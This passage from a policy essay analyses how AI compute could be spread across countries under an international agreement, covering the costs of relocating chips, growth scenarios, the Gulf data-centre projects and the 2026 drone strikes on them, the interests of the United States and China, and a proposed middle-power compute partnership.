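A 20% cap would also satisfy only the relative test, because a host with 8.8 million H100e could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in less than two days.

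### Moving chips that are already in use

Chips are easier to move than the buildings and power supplies they need. By the end of 2025, the Abilene site was running about 100,000 GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, or roughly 0.8 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, 23 million H100e would need about 18 gigawatts, the same as eighteen sites the size of New Carlisle.

Most of the money already spent went on equipment that would be moved. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research that computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data centre's capital cost. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, the equipment to be moved would cost around $700 billion to buy new, and buildings and power systems for it would cost perhaps $180 billion. That sum is large but not unreasonable, given that companies and governments are spending almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026.

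The wait could be a bigger obstacle than the cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a major operator typically takes from approval of a project to running the first chips:

| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| Most others studied | 24 to 36 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These estimates are uncertain and leave out early planning and land permits. Timelines also vary widely between projects. OpenAI powered up the first part of Abilene in thirteen months, while the American company Colt took six years after buying land to open a smaller data centre in Mumbai. The electricity grid is the usual cause of delay. On-site gas turbines can save a year or more, but they have long waiting lists and are hard to use for the very largest sites.

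Electricity supply limits which countries can host a large share. A country with 8.8 million H100e would need about 7 gigawatts, or 62 terawatt-hours a year, not counting cooling. That is 3% of what India generated in 2023, but about 8% of what all the Gulf countries generated together.

If the new buildings were ready first, the chips would be out of use only while they travelled. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, idling 18 gigawatts of chips for a month would cost their owners about $36 billion. The loss would be far larger if the chips sat idle until the buildings were finished, so the agreement should not set a moving date before the hosts have working power supplies.

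### Sending only new chips abroad

Leaving American chips in place and sending all new ones to other countries would avoid the lost revenue. If the world's stock grows by a factor of *g* each year and no chips wear out, the American share after *t* years is 72% / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the American share would fall to 20% in 16 months.

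Replacing worn-out chips speeds up the shift, but not by much at first, because most chips are still new. When a stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, more than 60% of it is less than a year old. Companies replace chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The table assumes that chips last four years, that new hosts receive all additional chips as well as the replacements for worn-out American ones, and that the necessary buildings are ready.

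| Yearly growth in the world's stock | Time until the US has 20% | Time until the US has 5% | Added power abroad when the US reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold, as now | 15 months | 2.5 years | 84 gigawatts |
| 1.5-fold | 2.5 years | 3.6 years | 68 gigawatts |
| 1.2-fold | 3.3 years | 3.8 years | 41 gigawatts |
| No growth | 3.7 years | 3.9 years | 18 gigawatts |

The first row is not achievable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres worldwide will use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030, and other countries could hardly build most of that in 15 months. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, but probably not by enough. Supply would have to slow to match the speed of construction, so three to four years is more realistic. Waiting for the first new buildings could add another two years.

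With no growth, the agreement relies entirely on old chips wearing out. The American share reaches 20% after 2.7 years if chips last three years instead of four, and after 5.7 years if they last six. Owners who expected no replacements would also try to make their chips last longer, so the agreement would need to set a deadline for retiring them.

Growth lowers the largest host's share of compute but not the amount it could seize. In the first row, the United States would still have about 29 million H100e after 15 months, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in 12 hours. Only moving or retiring chips reduces that number quickly. An agreement like the MIRI draft, which limits chip production, would therefore depend mainly on moving chips and waiting for them to wear out. Under Plan A, the growing supply could go to new hosts instead.

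Rules about where new chips go should be fairly easy to enforce, since TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. China's own production is the main exception, and it is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

The best way to save time would be to start construction before governments finish negotiating. Operators usually install chips near the end of construction, so a future host could prepare sites with power and cooling but no chips. An empty data centre costs about a fifth as much as a full one and contains no compute to seize. France has already identified several sites for quick development.

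Until the new sites fill up, most of the chips would still be in the United States, much as the atomic plants would have been during the stages proposed in 1946. Negotiators could make each reduction in the American share depend on inspectors confirming that China was keeping the agreement. China would want some protection during the same period, such as codes that let it shut down some of the chips in the United States.

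### What the Gulf projects have shown

The Gulf states have gone furthest in attracting American AI compute. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier data centres there. The Emirati company G42 agreed to build Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate it. The US government controls the supply of chips through export licences, while the Emirati government controls the territory and the electricity.

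Non-American companies would own some of the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 GB300-class chips each to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Each purchase would amount to about 130,000 H100e, under the illustrative country cap of 160,000.

This division of control gives an American operator some influence in a commercial dispute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host does not automatically control the models on its territory and still depends on foreign companies for hardware and updates. But a host can tax the operator, require it to work with local partners and inspect the site. They also suggest that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could do real harm by taking it offline, much as oil exporters can by cutting production.

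A regional war is a different danger, and dividing a pool between neighbouring countries gives little protection against it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the Iranian drone attacks of 1 March 2026, which hit Amazon data centres in two host countries at once, one in Bahrain and two in the Emirates. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

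The Brookings paper describes four risks to American AI infrastructure abroad:

- Spies or insiders could steal models, chips or training data, or sabotage the site.
- The host's laws could force a company to hand over data or change how it operates.
- The United States could come to depend on the host, which could then use this as leverage in a crisis.
- An enemy could attack the site, and no agreement with the host can guarantee its safety.

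The Brookings paper recommends deciding which kinds of computing can go to which countries and under what conditions. It doesn't conclude that companies should stay at home. For a pooling agreement, the recommendation might mean keeping the most capable models out of hosts with weak security while still giving those hosts chips for ordinary use. The paper is the first in a series, with funding from Google's charity, and it leaves the likelihood and severity of each risk to later work.

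The strikes might have little effect on the economics of hosting. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a short war that delays construction in the Emirates by six months and raises other costs, and found that a data centre there would be worth only 1.7% less than one in the United States. In a longer war, the gap would be 7.8%. Both scenarios assume that war insurance costs at most 1% of the capital invested each year. They cite an estimate that the price in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If prices stayed that high and owners insured everything, the gap would be much larger.

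### What the largest holders would want

The United States has its own reasons to build abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that it cannot host all the world's AI infrastructure because its grid lacks capacity, local opposition is growing, and many foreign customers will want data centres nearby. But they want the new sites to go mainly to democratic allies and hope to keep China behind. Moving a third of American compute to Japan, Canada and Europe would suit that strategy.

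A 20% cap would require much more of the United States, which would lose most of its domestic compute, while China could double its share. American companies could still own chips abroad and earn money from them, but Washington would have to trust foreign governments in a crisis. It would also be giving up a growing lead, so it would need something in return that it cannot get by staying ahead, such as a reliable limit on dangerous AI everywhere.

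The cap could also protect the United States later. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States and can approve large projects faster. If Chinese companies learned to make enough good chips, China could outbuild the United States. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei suggests that they are not close to doing so, which makes this future protection a weak argument for an American president to use now.

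China would gain more from the new distribution, but it would have to declare all its chips, including smuggled ones. An amnesty would make an honest declaration easier, although American officials would dislike rewarding smuggling. China would object if most of the new hosts were American allies, and might insist that some chips go to countries it trusts, where Chinese companies would run them.

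Countries with few chips would be easier to persuade. Hosting brings tax revenue, some jobs and more say over how companies use AI. India already offers data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, and Britain offers them cheaper electricity and faster planning approval. But a host also has to supply a lot of electricity and may become a military target. If foreigners own the chips and models, the host may feel it has taken on these burdens for someone else's benefit. Several of these countries would rather control their own AI.

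### Starting without the United States and China

The Oxford blueprint describes how a wider spread could begin without either of the two largest holders. Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized AI powers to pool compute, researchers and data to develop frontier models together. They argue that a country that imports models risks losing access to them, but may fall behind without them. Most countries could not afford a national programme. They project that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, and a single leading training run nearly $7 billion, though they warn that such figures are unreliable.

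The partnership would have a few core facilities rather than one per member, because researchers work better in large groups. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and receive rights to the models in proportion. The closest precedent is CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members pay according to their means. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

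The partnership's compute would come partly from the European Union's planned "Gigafactories", five data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each. Abecassis and colleagues expected them by 2027, but that schedule looks doubtful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that construction still had not begun, more than a year after the announcement.

Even if all five opened, the world's distribution of AI compute would hardly change. With 500,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's GB300, they would add about 1.9 million H100e. Adding that to today's stock would lower the American share from 72% to 69%. The partnership would have to be many times larger to bring the American share near 20%.

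The partnership could still make a seizure by someone else less decisive. With 1.9 million H100e, its members could complete a Grok 4-sized training run in about ten days, even across separate sites. They would also have their own staff and models, which most new hosts would lack. But their model, like any that matches a rival's, would help only against one country's dominance, not against an AI that nobody can control. Abecassis and colleagues want responsible development to be one of the partnership's main goals, and members would have to keep to that goal even when they were behind.

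The members would also need rules about seizing compute from one another. With most of the chips in a few core facilities, two or three governments could take over the whole project. A cap on each member's share would be easier to agree on before construction, when no member would yet have a large lead to give up.

The partnership would still depend partly on the United States, because it would need American-designed chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that coalitions without Washington will lack the scale to compete with China, and that leading a coalition would serve American interests better than watching others form one. An American government that agreed could refuse export licences or demand a role in the project. The middle powers could therefore start building data centres without American consent, but they would need it to get the chips.
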